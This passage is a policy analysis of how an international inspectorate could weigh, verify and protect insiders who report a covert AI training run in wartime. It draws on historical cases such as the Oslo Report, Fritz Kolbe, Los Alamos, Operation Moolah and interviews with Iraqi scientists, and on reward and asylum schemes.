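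The strength of a report as evidence depends on how much more likely the report is if the programme exists than if it doesn't. Suppose a story like Curveball's is twice as likely if the laboratories are real. An inspectorate that started with a 10% suspicion should raise it to about 18%. A hostile government that started at 90% would go to about 95%, and might decide that this was enough to justify an air strike. Both updated correctly, but they still disagree because they began with different beliefs and the report was too weak to change them much.

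Four such reports would raise the inspectorate's estimate from 10% to 64% if they were independent. If three of the sources were repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 18%, its level after the first report. An inspectorate therefore has to ask each source how he knows, and keep track of which reports share an origin. It also has to decide in advance what evidence would count against a violation, because no search can clear the accused if failing to find a laboratory is treated as proof that it was well hidden.

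Portnoy's plan would send reports first to the rival power, the most suspicious reader. In Iraq, the international inspectors were sometimes the better judges. When the United States gave the IAEA documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, the agency immediately saw that they were forged. They contained misspellings, forged signatures and a date given as a Wednesday that was a Friday. American analysts had taken months to ask for copies. Kamel told inspectors in Amman that a faxed document about the nuclear programme was fake, and the IAEA's representative had reached the same conclusion.

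### Traces that could confirm a secret training run

A training run leaves no trace as hard to remove as the uranium from calutrons, which workers couldn't scrub away completely. The chips look the same afterwards, and an operator can take the finished model elsewhere on a disk. Some traces may still last long enough to check the engineer's story, but the fewest people know about the traces that would prove the most.

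| Trace | What it could confirm | Main weakness | Danger to the insider if inspectors ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and power at an undeclared site | A large data centre exists | It might be doing permitted work | Low, since a satellite could have found it |
| Detailed power readings at a declared site | A heavy job ran day and night with regular pauses | The operator can disguise the pattern | Low, if every site supplies them |
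| Invoices and delivery records | The site has more chips than its government declared | Shell companies can hide the buyer | Moderate, since few clerks saw them |
| Job logs and saved copies of the model | What the chips were training | The operator can delete or fake them | High, since perhaps a dozen people knew |

The power readings are the most promising way to check her story at the declared site. Hospitals and ministries usually make fewer requests at night, whereas a training run can keep the chips busy around the clock. If the chips pause together whenever the system saves a copy of the model, frequent enough readings might also show a small dip every few hours. A monthly electricity bill would show neither pattern. The operator could also fill the dips with useless calculations, so their absence wouldn't prove her wrong.

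A good test would use a detail an outsider could not easily guess. For example, the engineer might remember that a cooling pump failed at three in the morning on the ninth and stopped the job for six hours. If the readings show a matching drop, her story becomes much more credible. A planted source could also know about the pump, so the match would show that someone had inside access, but not that the job was forbidden.

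Inspectors should already be collecting readings from every declared site, or ask every site for the whole month's readings. They must not ask the site specifically for its readings from the early hours of the ninth. The inspectorate could then use her report to decide where to look and base its accusation only on what it finds there, as inspectors in Baghdad could once they had the nuclear archive. It would also have to hide its reasons for looking, which is harder when it suddenly focuses on one site.

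Protecting a source can make it harder to check her claims. In Curveball's case, CIA officers warned that Iraq would kill the family he had left behind if his identity came out. That was a good reason to keep his name secret, but not to stop a second team from questioning him. A small group inside the inspectorate could know the insider's identity and test her account, while a separate group decided whether the evidence was strong enough to act on. The first group would have to report every serious doubt to the second in writing. In December 2002 the written summary of the CIA's argument about Curveball played down the doubts, and the commission noticed that criticism of him became milder as it passed to more senior officials.

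### Acting on a report without revealing who made it

Even an inspectorate that keeps every report confidential can expose an insider by acting on what she says. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this problem with three players. A monitor sees whether an agent is misbehaving and can send a report that nobody can verify. A principal decides whether to intervene. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes. Here, the engineer is the monitor, her government is the agent and the inspectorate is the principal.

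If the inspectorate inspects only after a report, every inspection proves that somebody talked. The government can then threaten terrible punishment and, if the threat works, never have to carry it out, because nobody reports and no inspectors come. To make its response less predictable, the inspectorate should carry out some inspections without a report and leave some reports without an inspection.

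Suppose there are 100 similar sites and insiders have reported 20 of them. The inspectorate visits 60% of the reported sites and 30% of the others, which makes 12 visits after a report and 24 without one. A government that sees inspectors arrive can infer only a one-in-three chance that somebody talked. If a dozen people knew about the job, the average chance that any one of them talked is about 3%, compared with about 8% if inspectors visited only reported sites.

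This protection requires the inspectorate to make 24 visits without a tip and, at least at first, to take no action on 8 reports that may be true. It would also require a treaty that permits random challenge inspections, which Article X rules out.

Random visits also make the government's threats harder to sustain. To keep them believable, it has to punish people even after inspections that nobody caused. The dozen people who know about the job are probably also the ones who can run it, so locking them all up would damage the programme, though a wartime security service might do it anyway.

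Harsh penalties for the accused can make reports less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person in power who may abuse several people, each of whom can report it. If conviction brings a very heavy punishment, each potential accuser's decision depends more on whether she expects others to report. The reports can then become almost uninformative, and crime more common. One remedy in the paper is a lighter punishment.

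Their model only partly fits an AI treaty, because each victim in it knows about a separate offence, whereas the twelve people at the data centre all saw the same job and could confirm each other's accounts. Still, an engineer who expects her report to lead to an air strike has reason to stay silent, and someone who wants a strike has reason to lie. Limiting the first response to meter readings and questions would attract fewer liars and frighten fewer honest people.

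In wartime the inspectorate may be unable to visit any site, so it cannot hide a visit prompted by an insider's report among random ones. A rival that received the report could still bomb the data centre, but this might expose the source, because the rival could hardly bomb other data centres at random as cover.

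## Insiders who passed on weapons secrets during a war

A country at war can keep inspectors out, but people have still managed to send weapons secrets abroad. The best-documented examples come from the Second World War. They show whether insiders will take the risk in wartime, how they get information out and how long recipients take to believe it. None of these insiders exposed a treaty violation, so their cases can't show how an inspectorate would have handled a report of one.

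### The Oslo Report

Early in November 1939, two months into the war, the naval attaché at the British embassy in Oslo received an anonymous letter offering information about new German weapons. If the British wanted it, the BBC was to open its German news broadcast with the words "Hullo, hier ist London". The BBC did so, and a parcel reached the embassy. According to Sterrenburg's *The Oslo Report 1939*, the parcel contained a typed report of about seven pages and an electronic tube for a fuse that would set off a shell close to its target.

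The writer was Hans Ferdinand Mayer, who ran the research laboratory of the electrical company Siemens. He negotiated with foreign firms for Siemens, which gave him a reason to visit Norway, then still neutral. His signal let the British answer him without knowing his name or address. Anyone in Europe could hear the answer on the BBC, but only Mayer knew what it meant. An inspectorate could acknowledge the engineer's report in the same way. The British could not ask Mayer any questions, however.

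Mayer described rocket-powered gliders that would skim over the sea towards a ship, torpedoes that steered by the noise of a ship's engines, and a test centre at Peenemünde. He also revealed that Germany had working radar, which he said had picked up British bombers 120 kilometres from the coast.

According to the Military Intelligence Museum, many British officials thought the report was a hoax by German military intelligence, partly because they couldn't see how one man could know so much. Sterrenburg shows that they also had better reasons to doubt it. The first item put German production of Junkers 88 bombers at about 5,000 a month. Even allowing for losses, the German air force would have had to train more than 12,000 new airmen every month to fly them. It had fewer than 50 of the bombers that autumn, and Germany built only about 15,000 during the war. The second item gave the name of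 Germany's first aircraft carrier as *Franken*, but the press had covered her launch less than a year earlier, when her real name, *Graf Zeppelin*, was on the hull in large letters.

Someone who judged Mayer by his first two items would have dismissed the rest. He was an expert on electronics, and his worst mistakes were about other subjects. *Who was the Oslo person?*, which includes extracts from a 1989 book on the affair, explains that he was well informed about projects that involved Siemens but knew of some others only from hearsay.

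Sterrenburg argues that the section on radar should have shown readers that the document was not a hoax. Every country with radar treated it as a precious secret, and a hoaxer would hardly reveal that Germany's sets were already in service just to make other claims look plausible. But only a reader who understood the secret's value would find this convincing, and many military intelligence officers lacked the technical knowledge. British experts were still arguing in 1941 about whether Germany had radar. An AI inspectorate would need staff who could tell a valuable training method from a textbook one.

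One reader with the right knowledge was R. V. Jones, a young physicist who had just taken charge of British scientific intelligence. CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* reproduces a 1947 lecture in which he explained how the report had helped him against the Y Apparatus, a system for guiding German bombers at night. Mayer had described a way of measuring how far a bomber was from its base:

1. A ground station transmits a radio wave that carries a low-frequency tone.
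2. The aircraft receives the tone and sends it back on a slightly different wavelength.
3. The station compares the returning tone with the original. The two are out of step by a phase angle of 4π*fa*/*c*, where *f* is the frequency of the tone, *a* is the distance to the aircraft and *c* is the speed of light.

With a tone of 150 cycles a second, the angle makes one full turn over 1,000 kilometres, which gives a rough distance. Adding a tone of 1,500 cycles a second gives a more precise distance, because the angle for that tone makes a full turn every 100 kilometres. Jones guessed that the Y Apparatus would use this method. He had several months to prepare, and the British jammed the apparatus the first time the Germans relied on it to lead other bombers to a target.

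The report didn't help against two earlier guidance systems because Mayer had not mentioned them. Sterrenburg doubts that Britain would have gained much more by believing all of it immediately, because nobody could jam a radio-controlled weapon without knowing its frequency. The report was most useful as a list of things to look out for. Jones reread it in quiet moments to see what might be coming next, and trusted it more as the weapons it described appeared. An inspectorate should keep reports it can't confirm and return to them when new evidence turns up.

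In 1943 the Gestapo arrested Mayer for listening to the BBC and criticising the regime. He spent the rest of the war in concentration camps, but the Gestapo apparently never connected him with the report. No British official could have given him away, because none of them knew who he was. Jones identified him only after the war and kept his name secret until Mayer and his wife had died. Rotblat later suggested ignoring anonymous reports, which would have meant ignoring Mayer's.

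### Fritz Kolbe's journey to Bern

Fritz Kolbe was willing to give his name and had documents. He sorted incoming telegrams for Karl Ritter, who linked the German Foreign Office with the military high command, and Kolbe was supposed to destroy the secret copies that reached his office. He had always refused to join the Nazi Party. According to *A Time to Act* (Bradsher, 2002), Kolbe knew that passing on the telegrams would be treason, but concluded that nobody owed obedience to Hitler's regime. A Catholic prelate he respected had declared him free of any oath to Hitler and persuaded him to stay in his job and use it against the Nazis instead of escaping to Switzerland.

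Kolbe needed almost two years to get his evidence to the Americans. In late 1941 he tried and failed to reach American diplomats in Berlin through church contacts, and the embassy soon closed. His superiors refused him a skiing holiday in 1942, and in 1943 they told him that his divorce from his Swiss wife could wait and that they had enough couriers. A friend in the courier section finally arranged for him to carry the diplomatic bag to Bern in August 1943. Border police did not search diplomatic couriers. Bradsher writes that Kolbe strapped the telegrams to his leg, while Quibble writes in *Alias George Wood*, a case history from the CIA's archives, that he hid them in an oversized official envelope.

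In Bern, Kolbe sent a friend, the businessman Ernesto Kocherthaler, to the British embassy with a sample telegram. One diplomat was too busy to see him. A second official dismissed him because he would not name his source. The military attaché, Colonel Henry Cartwright, showed him out without looking at the telegram.

The British had reasons to be careful, but none of them justified leaving the document unread. In 1939, Gestapo agents posing as opponents of Hitler had kidnapped two British intelligence officers at Venlo in the Netherlands, and German intelligence had since tried several times to plant an agent on Cartwright. Britain also feared that the Soviet Union would suspect it of making a separate deal with Germans.

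The next morning, Kocherthaler took 16 telegrams to the Americans, with an introduction from a banker. Allen Dulles ran the Bern office of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence service. He thought the offer might be a trap. Germany might want him to send the texts to Washington in code, so that its codebreakers could compare the coded messages with the originals. Or someone might be trying to get the Swiss to expel him for spying. Dulles saw "just the glimmer of a chance" that Kolbe was honest, and agreed to meet him. Kolbe talked for hours, refused money and did not try to steer the conversation as a planted agent might have.

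### Nine months of doubt

Dulles was fully convinced by the end of 1943, but his superiors and the British took longer. Quibble follows their doubts almost month by month:

- In November 1943 London accepted that the documents were authentic, but the British suspected that Germany was supplying true information to prepare for a great deception. In this sense they considered the documents "genuine fakes". They had also discovered that a Captain Kolbe had been involved in 1924 with a man who passed on false reports.
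- In January 1944 Colonel Alfred McCormack of American military intelligence was "slightly inclined" to think one report spurious, but said he couldn't really tell from a paraphrase, which was all the OSS had let him see.
- In March McCormack thought he had caught Kolbe out. Kolbe had reported that the German command in Italy had ordered the destruction of Rome's bridges if its troops had to leave. McCormack objected that only Hitler could decide that.
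- In April the British finished checking all Kolbe's earlier reports and found only 4% of them inaccurate. The same month he delivered more than 200 new documents, including German officers' accounts of a tour of Japanese-held territory, which the American military badly wanted.

In May, almost nine months after Kolbe first visited Bern, military intelligence agreed to circulate his reports to eleven senior officers in Washington. It took that long even though he had hundreds of documents and a sympathetic listener. The engineer's training run takes 29 days, about a ninth of that time.

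The theory of genuine fakes was hard to refute because every accurate document was consistent with it. Dulles pointed out that the Allies were about to invade France, so if Germany had been preparing a great deception, April 1944 was the time to use it. An inspectorate could test a suspected source the same way, by deciding in advance when a deceiver would have to start lying and trusting the source more if that moment passed without a lie.

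Security measures also made Kolbe's reports less convincing. Dulles reworded many telegrams so that German codebreakers could not match them with the originals, and admitted that the rewording removed much of their value. Some readers in Washington received little or no description of the source. An inspectorate that removes identifying details from the engineer's report will have the same problem, so at least a few people should see the original.

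Kolbe could see little of this from Berlin. In one letter he asked for a postcard about winter sports that would mention three ski jumps if his recent messages had arrived. In May 1944 he sent details of smuggling from Spain that the Allies had still not stopped, and asked, "When are you going to wake up?" By the end of the war he had supplied more than 1,600 German diplomatic documents. But postwar Germany rejected him, according to the History News Network, and he ended up selling chainsaws for an American manufacturer.

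### Paul Rosbaud and MI6's silence

Much less is certain about Paul Rosbaud, a scientific editor in Germany whose work kept him in touch with the country's leading scientists. In his 1986 book *The Griffin*, Arnold Kramish claimed that Rosbaud had spied for Britain during the war. Later writers credit Rosbaud with easing fears of a German atomic bomb. According to an American Physical Society article, there is good evidence that he passed on his information about the bomb in 1942. The article adds that his role was confirmed by Jones and by Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the American mission that investigated German nuclear research.

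But MI6, the British intelligence service, has withheld official confirmation and any account of what it did with the information. Rosbaud's nephew complained to a tribunal in 2006 to find out whether the story was true, according to the tribunal's judgment (Burton, 2008).

An intelligence service that won't name its sources decades after their deaths gives new sources a reason to trust it. The same silence seemed safest for an inspectorate after the Bullerjahn case. But it also means outsiders can't tell exactly what Rosbaud reported, or whether anyone acted on it. If the story is right, an insider can also do a great deal of good by reporting that a feared programme is making little progress. That could slow an arms race, but only if the news reaches the people running the rival programme and they are willing to stop.

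### Spies and a resigner at Los Alamos

The United States built its atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, and many scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Some of those working at the project's laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, passed secrets to the Soviet Union, which was then an American ally. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain and came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he first approached the Soviets, told them about the same design. Neither man knew that the other was spying, so the Soviet Union could compare two independent reports, and its physicists could check whether the science made sense.

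Fuchs confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. That was the maximum for giving secrets to a country that had not been an enemy at the time. If he had given them to Germany, he could have faced a treason charge and the death penalty. American officials questioned Hall but never charged him. Their main evidence came from decoded Soviet messages, and they did not want to reveal in court that they could read them. A government may therefore choose not to charge an informant in order to protect its own secrets, but no informant could count on that.

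The CIA's *The Scientific Intelligencer* describes trained scientists as rare but outstandingly valuable secret agents, and gives as examples Fuchs and the unknown person who wrote the Oslo Report. Fuchs spied because he was a committed communist, while Mayer, later identified as the report's writer, acted because he opposed his own country's rulers. Hall sympathised with the Soviet Union, but later said he acted mainly because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb.

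Joseph Rotblat, who would later propose a legal duty to report violations, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when it was clear that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. American security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was really leaving, and he kept the project secret. He seems to have been the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience, although others shared some of his doubts.

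Hall believed that his conscience required him to talk, so ideology and conscience don't neatly separate the insiders who talked from those who left. Fuchs and Hall both had a recipient they trusted and couriers who could carry their information. Rotblat had a strong objection but nobody to take it to, because no treaty restricted the bomb and no inspectorate existed. If there had been an inspectorate, he might have told it what he knew. An AI inspectorate would have to win the trust of people like him while competing with foreign intelligence services, which already have couriers.

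Los Alamos also shows why a government can't always compartmentalise work as strictly as it wants. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to keep the scientists' work separate, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on freer discussion so that they could solve problems faster. That openness is partly why a 19-year-old could learn so much about the bomb. A state rushing to finish an AI system during a war would face the same choice between secrecy and speed, and each researcher it let into the discussion would be another person who could report the programme.

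### Treason cases in the Russia-Ukraine war

Russian convictions for treason and related offences have risen steeply since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, to around 360 in 2024. Most defendants were not weapons insiders, and some had done very little. Ksenia Karelina, a Russian-American amateur ballet dancer, received 12 years in August 2024 for giving about $50 to a charity that helps Ukraine. Russia released her in a prisoner exchange in April 2025.

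Scientists resemble the engineer more than other defendants do. In 2022 and 2023 Russia arrested three specialists in hypersonic flight from one institute in Novosibirsk. Anatoly Maslov received 14 years in May 2024, and the institute's director, Alexander Shiplyuk, received 15 years that September. Their colleagues wrote in an open letter that the institute had repeatedly checked the men's work for restricted information and found none. They asked how they could keep doing their jobs if an article or a conference talk could lead to a treason charge. The trials were secret, so outsiders can't weigh the evidence. But a scientist who has watched this happen may avoid foreign colleagues altogether, and will then have no chance to pass on secrets as Mayer did in Oslo.

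Ukraine has opened thousands of treason cases, and treason under martial law can carry a life sentence there. Many of the accused allegedly told Russian forces where Ukrainian troops were. Ukraine has good reason to prosecute this, since it can get soldiers killed. An engineer in a democracy under attack should therefore expect little leniency if she sends military information abroad, whatever her reasons.

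Phones have made it much easier to send military information to an enemy. Ukraine runs a chatbot through which people can report Russian troop movements, and it has offered rewards to Russian pilots who defect with their aircraft. In 2023 the CIA published a Russian-language video explaining how to contact it through the Tor network. But security services can use the same technology to trap would-be informants. First Department, a group of lawyers who defend Russians accused of treason, has described cases in which Russian officers posed online as Ukrainian recruiters.

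### Ways out of a country at war

Mayer and Kolbe each had work that allowed them to travel to a neutral country, where they handed over their information. They also supplied details that the recipients could eventually check. Jones saw the weapons Mayer had described come into use, and British codebreakers could compare Kolbe's telegrams with the coded messages they had intercepted. The engineer knows many details that inspectors could check, but she has no reason to travel.

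Kolbe got round this problem by giving sealed letters, and later rolls of film, to colleagues who travelled to Switzerland between his own trips and did not know what they were carrying. Sometimes he disguised the film as an ordinary errand, such as a watch that needed repairing. The engineer could do the same by hiding material in the luggage of a purchasing agent who was going abroad. But if the police searched the luggage and did not believe that the agent knew nothing, she would have put him in prison for a risk he had not agreed to take.

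These cases are well known because they succeeded. Kolbe told Dulles that about 50 people in the German Foreign Office belonged to the opposition, but his story doesn't show how many of them tried to reach the Allies and never got an exit permit. Several of his friends went to concentration camps for distributing leaflets, and one was killed. Kolbe narrowly missed a meeting of the people who plotted to kill Hitler in July 1944. Someone at the meeting listed those present, and the Gestapo later found the list.

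Other reports may have reached a foreign embassy that never passed them on. If the Americans had also turned Kocherthaler away, he might appear in the records only as another suspected fraud, and Kolbe might not appear at all. Mayer's anonymous letter would have left even less trace if the attaché had thrown it away. Mayer and Kolbe may have needed neutral territory, permission to travel and checkable detail to succeed, but nobody knows how many others had all three and failed.

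## The record of rewards, asylum and resettlement

Mayer and Kolbe helped their country's enemies without asking for money or a new home. An AI treaty could not rely on many people like them, so most proposals would offer insiders payment, asylum or both. Governments have made such offers to enemy pilots, weapons scientists and informants for decades, with mixed results.

### Operation Moolah

In the spring of 1953, American commanders in Korea wanted a working MiG-15, the Soviet-built jet fighter that had forced their bombers to stop flying by day. General Mark Clark, who led the UN forces, offered asylum and $50,000 to any pilot who landed a modern combat jet in South Korea, and another $50,000 to the first one who did. The combined $100,000 would be worth more than $1 million today. Friedman's *Operation Moolah* describes how two bombers dropped over a million leaflets along the Yalu River,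 North Korea's border with China, while fourteen radio stations broadcast the offer in four languages. No pilot had come by the armistice in July, and most of the planners wrote the operation off, according to *The US Failed to Capture a MiG-15* (2026).

On 21 September a North Korean lieutenant, No Kum-sok, landed a MiG-15 at an air base near Seoul. He had never heard of the reward. When the leaflets fell, his squadron was at a base in China, about 50 miles north of the river, and had no radio. He had been planning his escape since he was 17. He told Friedman that the money would have meant little to North Korean pilots, because they couldn't tell whether the offer was genuine and didn't know what a dollar would buy. He thought a guarantee of freedom and a job in America would have worked better.

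The leaflets also gave a route that No thought would have got him killed. It went out over the Yellow Sea and then towards Seoul at 6,100 metres, where American fighter pilots who knew nothing of the plan could easily have shot him down. He waited for the armistice and took off from a base near the border. An inspectorate could make the same mistake if it planned an insider's escape without asking anyone who knew how the police guarded the route.

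The Americans had promised a reward, but nobody had set aside any money for it, according to Burrett (2010) in *The MiG-15 and the Kadena connection*. President Eisenhower thought people should defect out of conviction, and his administration secretly tried to avoid paying. The CIA wanted No to have the full reward so it could tell other contacts that America kept its word. More than eight months after No landed, a banker offered him a compromise, a trust fund that would pay him $5,000 at once and then $250 a month. At that rate the money would have lasted for over 30 years. Suspecting a trick, No refused to sign for two days.

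The Air Force gained less than it had hoped because the war was already over. No spent seven months answering questions and taught the American test pilots how to avoid fatal accidents in his aircraft. The test pilots concluded that the aircraft was about as good as their own best fighter and that the pilot's experience mattered more than which of the two he flew.

The offer may have done more good by frightening the other side's commanders. They kept their MiGs on the ground for the first eight days after it was made. Over the 90 days up to the armistice, American pilots shot down 13.6% of the MiGs they met, compared with 4.4% in the 90 days before the offer. Supporters of the operation think the commanders had replaced experienced pilots they distrusted with loyal beginners. But bad weather might explain the eight days on the ground, and the losses might have risen because American fighters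 had started waiting near the MiGs' airfields to catch them taking off and landing.

A large reward for reporting a covert AI programme could lead a nervous government to remove talented engineers whose loyalty it doubted. That would slow the work down, but it would also remove the people most likely to report the programme.

### Maxim Kuzminov's helicopter

Ukraine passed a law in April 2022 that pays Russian soldiers for equipment they bring when they surrender. The rewards ranged from about $25,000 for a multiple rocket launcher to $1 million for a combat aircraft or a large warship, according to Forces News' *Ukrainians offer $1m to Russian fighters who give up warships or jets*. Maxim Kuzminov, a Russian captain, flew an Mi-8 helicopter to Ukraine in August 2023, 16 months after the law passed, and received about $500,000. He was the first Russian soldier to collect such a reward, as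 Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine pays USD 500,000 to Russian pilot who surrendered with Mi-8 helicopter* reported.

Kuzminov had contacted Ukrainian intelligence himself. It promised him money, new documents and security for his family, according to The Kyiv Independent. The Irish Times' *Spain shooting* (2024) reports that the operation took six months to prepare and that Ukraine got his family out of Russia before he flew. But Ukrainian forces killed the two other Russian servicemen on the helicopter, according to Michigan Public (2024).

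Ukraine gained a helicopter, the fighter-jet parts it was carrying and a propaganda film. A spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence told Kyiv Post that the number of Russian soldiers wanting to surrender had risen by 70%. However, his agency had a strong incentive to exaggerate, and asking how to surrender is a much smaller step than stealing an aircraft.

Both schemes paid for something the buyer could inspect on arrival, and the pilot flew in with his proof. An AI inspectorate could offer a similar bounty for a smuggled chip or a copy of a forbidden model. But the engineer at the wartime data centre can't move the 10,000 chips there, and someone else could have forged her logs.

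### Interviews outside Iraq

Scientists usually have information to offer instead of a machine. In November 2002, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* gave Iraq a final chance to prove that it had disarmed. It allowed inspectors from the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the commission that had replaced UNSCOM, to interview Iraqis wherever the inspectors chose. They could hold the interviews abroad, help the interviewees and their families travel, and exclude Iraqi officials from the room.

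The resolution did not offer asylum, which Article X would guarantee. TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that Cyprus agreed to host the interviews but refused to let anyone stay, although Britain and the United States had offered to take the scientists. The US Congress considered the Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act, a bill to give visas to people from Iraq's weapons programmes (Squassoni 2003, *Iraq*), but it never became law.

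Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists* reports that American officials asked UNMOVIC to court defectors, and that some wanted it to remove unwilling scientists by force. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, answered that his inspectors would not abduct anybody and were not "a defection agency". The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003* records that he agreed defectors had been a very important source, but did not see how he could take people abroad if their government would not let them leave.

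By 28 January 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 16 Iraqis for private interviews and had held none, according to an IAEA press statement (2003). The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* reports that UNMOVIC held 14 of the 54 interviews it requested before it left in March. The IAEA interviewed 17 people, but only two agreed to talk alone without a tape recorder. No Iraqi seems to have gone abroad for an interview. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the IAEA settled the terms for such interviews, but the invasion began before it could use them.

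Fear explains much of this. Al Bawaba's *Iraqi scientists refuse private interviews with U.N. inspectors* (2003) reported a claim by Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, that Saddam Hussein had ordered the killing of any scientist who cooperated, along with the scientist's family. Wolfowitz was making the case for war, and American intelligence on Iraq was often wrong. But Iraqi scientists already had reason to be afraid, because they knew what had happened to Hussein Kamel. Many insisted on having a witness in the room. A scientist who expected the police to question him afterwards would want one, because he couldn't otherwise prove that he had told the inspectors nothing.

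A clumsy invitation to leave could make things worse. One scientist told reporters that an inspector had suggested he leave Iraq by pretending to take his diabetic wife abroad for treatment. He said he had refused, and compared the inspectors to the mafia, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He was speaking publicly under a dictatorship, so he may have said what his government wanted to hear. Whether or not the story was true, colleagues considering an offer would have learned that it might become public.

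Iraqi scientists also had less to reveal than the Americans believed, because Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons years earlier. An honest scientist would have said so, and officials certain that the weapons existed might have treated him as a liar and sent him home. So these low numbers don't show how many scientists would accept the offer if they were working on a real secret programme.

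At least one Iraqi, Mahdi Obeidi, did have something to hand over. He had run Iraq's work on uranium centrifuges, and had kept plans and parts for one buried in his Baghdad garden since the early 1990s. Because he feared the government, he didn't tell the inspectors about them before the war. After Saddam fell in 2003, he dug them up for the Americans, and the CIA moved him and his family to the United States.

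### Visas for scientists and informants

American law has several routes for people with valuable secrets:

| Route | Who it is for | Places | Main obstacle for an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA quota, 1949 | People whose admission helps national security or intelligence | 100 a year, including immediate family | The CIA and other officials choose who comes |
| Soviet Scientists Immigration Act, 1992 | Experts in weapons and other advanced technology | 750, later raised to 950 | It covered only the former Soviet Union and has expired |
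| S visa, 1994 | Informants on crime and terrorism | 250 a year | An American law-enforcement agency must apply |

The CIA quota of 100 places a year is enough for only 25 households if each defector brings a spouse and two children. The CIA does not publish how many people it admits this way. That secrecy protects those who have come, but it also keeps anyone considering an offer from learning how the others fared.

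The United States passed the 1992 law because it feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea might hire Soviet weapons scientists, who had suddenly become poor. The law let them immigrate without a job offer, but did not require them to reveal anything. It is unclear how many came. That same year, the United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia agreed to create a science centre in Moscow, which reached far more people by paying for civilian research. Tens of thousands of scientists eventually took part without having to leave home. A treaty could fund similar work for researchers after a covert AI programme closed, to stop them from selling their skills.

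*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* suggests giving S visas to foreigners who report AI violations, and witness protection to those who receive threats of violence. The S visa already exists, but Congress designed it for people who help American investigators and prosecutors, and the authorities have used far fewer than the 250 places available each year. A foreign engineer reporting her own government's training run would seldom be a witness in an American criminal case, so the law would need a new category for her and a way to apply without first finding an American law enforcement officer to sponsor her.

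### Rewards for Justice and the CIA's videos

The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme, which began in 1984, offers money for information about terrorists, foreign hackers and North Korea's sources of funds, among other targets. The department says the programme has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people, about $2 million each on average. One informant received $30 million in 2003 for revealing where Saddam Hussein's sons Uday and Qusay were hiding. The programme can relocate informants and their families, and it accepts tips through the Tor network.

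The programme's best-known successes have been manhunts, where soldiers or police can confirm a tip by going to an address and seeing who is there. A tip about a training run inside China or Russia would be much harder to confirm. The Secretary of State also has sole discretion over payment, and American courts can't review the decision, so an informant has to trust whoever holds that office when payment is due.

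The CIA has also appealed directly to Chinese officials. In May 2025 it released two short films in Mandarin. One followed a senior official who feared he would be purged like his colleagues, and the other followed a junior official tired of working to make his superiors rich. An American official said that earlier films in Russian had brought in new sources, but the agency gave no figures. China's foreign ministry called the Mandarin films a provocation and promised to crack down on foreign infiltration.

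Some Chinese viewers may also remember what happened to earlier informants. According to American press reports, China killed or imprisoned around 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012, possibly after breaking into the system they used to communicate with the agency. In 2017 Beijing's city security bureau offered its own rewards of up to 500,000 yuan, then about $70,000, for information about spies. An engineer thinking about a foreign reward has to consider that her colleagues can collect a smaller one by reporting her, at little risk to themselves.

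The CIA's films publicly invite people to become recruited sources, so a government will find it easy to portray a treaty inspectorate's leaflets as more of the same. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to stop recruiting because a treaty exists. The inspectorate should at least avoid using the same websites, slogans or contact methods, and should keep its own staff out of any recruitment.

### Why the SEC's formula does not work on a state

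Financial regulators have the largest reward schemes. In the year to September 2023 the SEC awarded almost $600 million to 68 people, nearly half of it in a single payment of $279 million. Each reward comes from the wrongdoer's money and grows with the penalty.

The reward is *R* = *sF*, where *F* is the fine the regulator collects and *s* is the informant's share, from 10% to 30%. When nobody can make the violator pay, *F* is zero and so is the reward, whatever share the treaty promises. A court can seize a company's bank account, but it has no comparable power over the United States or China. Fining the company that ran a secret project wouldn't help much either, since the government that ordered the project could reimburse it.

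Iraq is a rare example of a state that paid. After its defeat in 1991, the Security Council took a share of its oil revenue to compensate the victims of its invasion of Kuwait, and Iraq had paid about $52 billion by 2022. An informant with a 10% share of that sum would have received about $5.2 billion. But collecting the money required a military defeat and strict control of Iraq's oil exports.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* cites economic research finding that the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting it. Both would be very large in a wartime AI programme, where the state may hope to win the war and the insider may be risking her life. Yet the SEC's formula would pay nothing to these insiders, who need the largest rewards.

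A fund that pays fixed sums would avoid this problem, but it could encourage staged violations. The same paper warns that a reward should be smaller than the fine, because otherwise the wrongdoer and the whistleblower can arrange a violation together and split the profit. If there is no fine, every reward is too large by this test. A government could break the treaty in some small way, have a loyal employee report it and take most of the money. Few governments would do this for $5 million. The chance to place a trusted agent in a rival's resettlement programme and learn how the inspectorate handles its sources would be a stronger incentive.

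The inspectorate could limit the damage by keeping new arrivals away from its other informants and paying little for reports of trivial violations. It might also pay in instalments over many years, although No Kum-sok's experience suggests that a frightened newcomer could take this for a trick.

### Relatives and exit bans

An informant who escapes is likely to leave someone behind. Article X covers relatives, but in practice only their own government can protect them. Defenders of asylum schemes reply that the family should leave first, as Kuzminov's did. This is the best answer available, and it worked for him because Russia still let most civilians travel. But his preparations took six months, about six times as long as the engineer's training run would take. If her husband and children suddenly went abroad while she was working on a secret project, her employer might notice. Her parents,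 her sister and her husband's parents might also be at risk, and no programme is likely to move them all.

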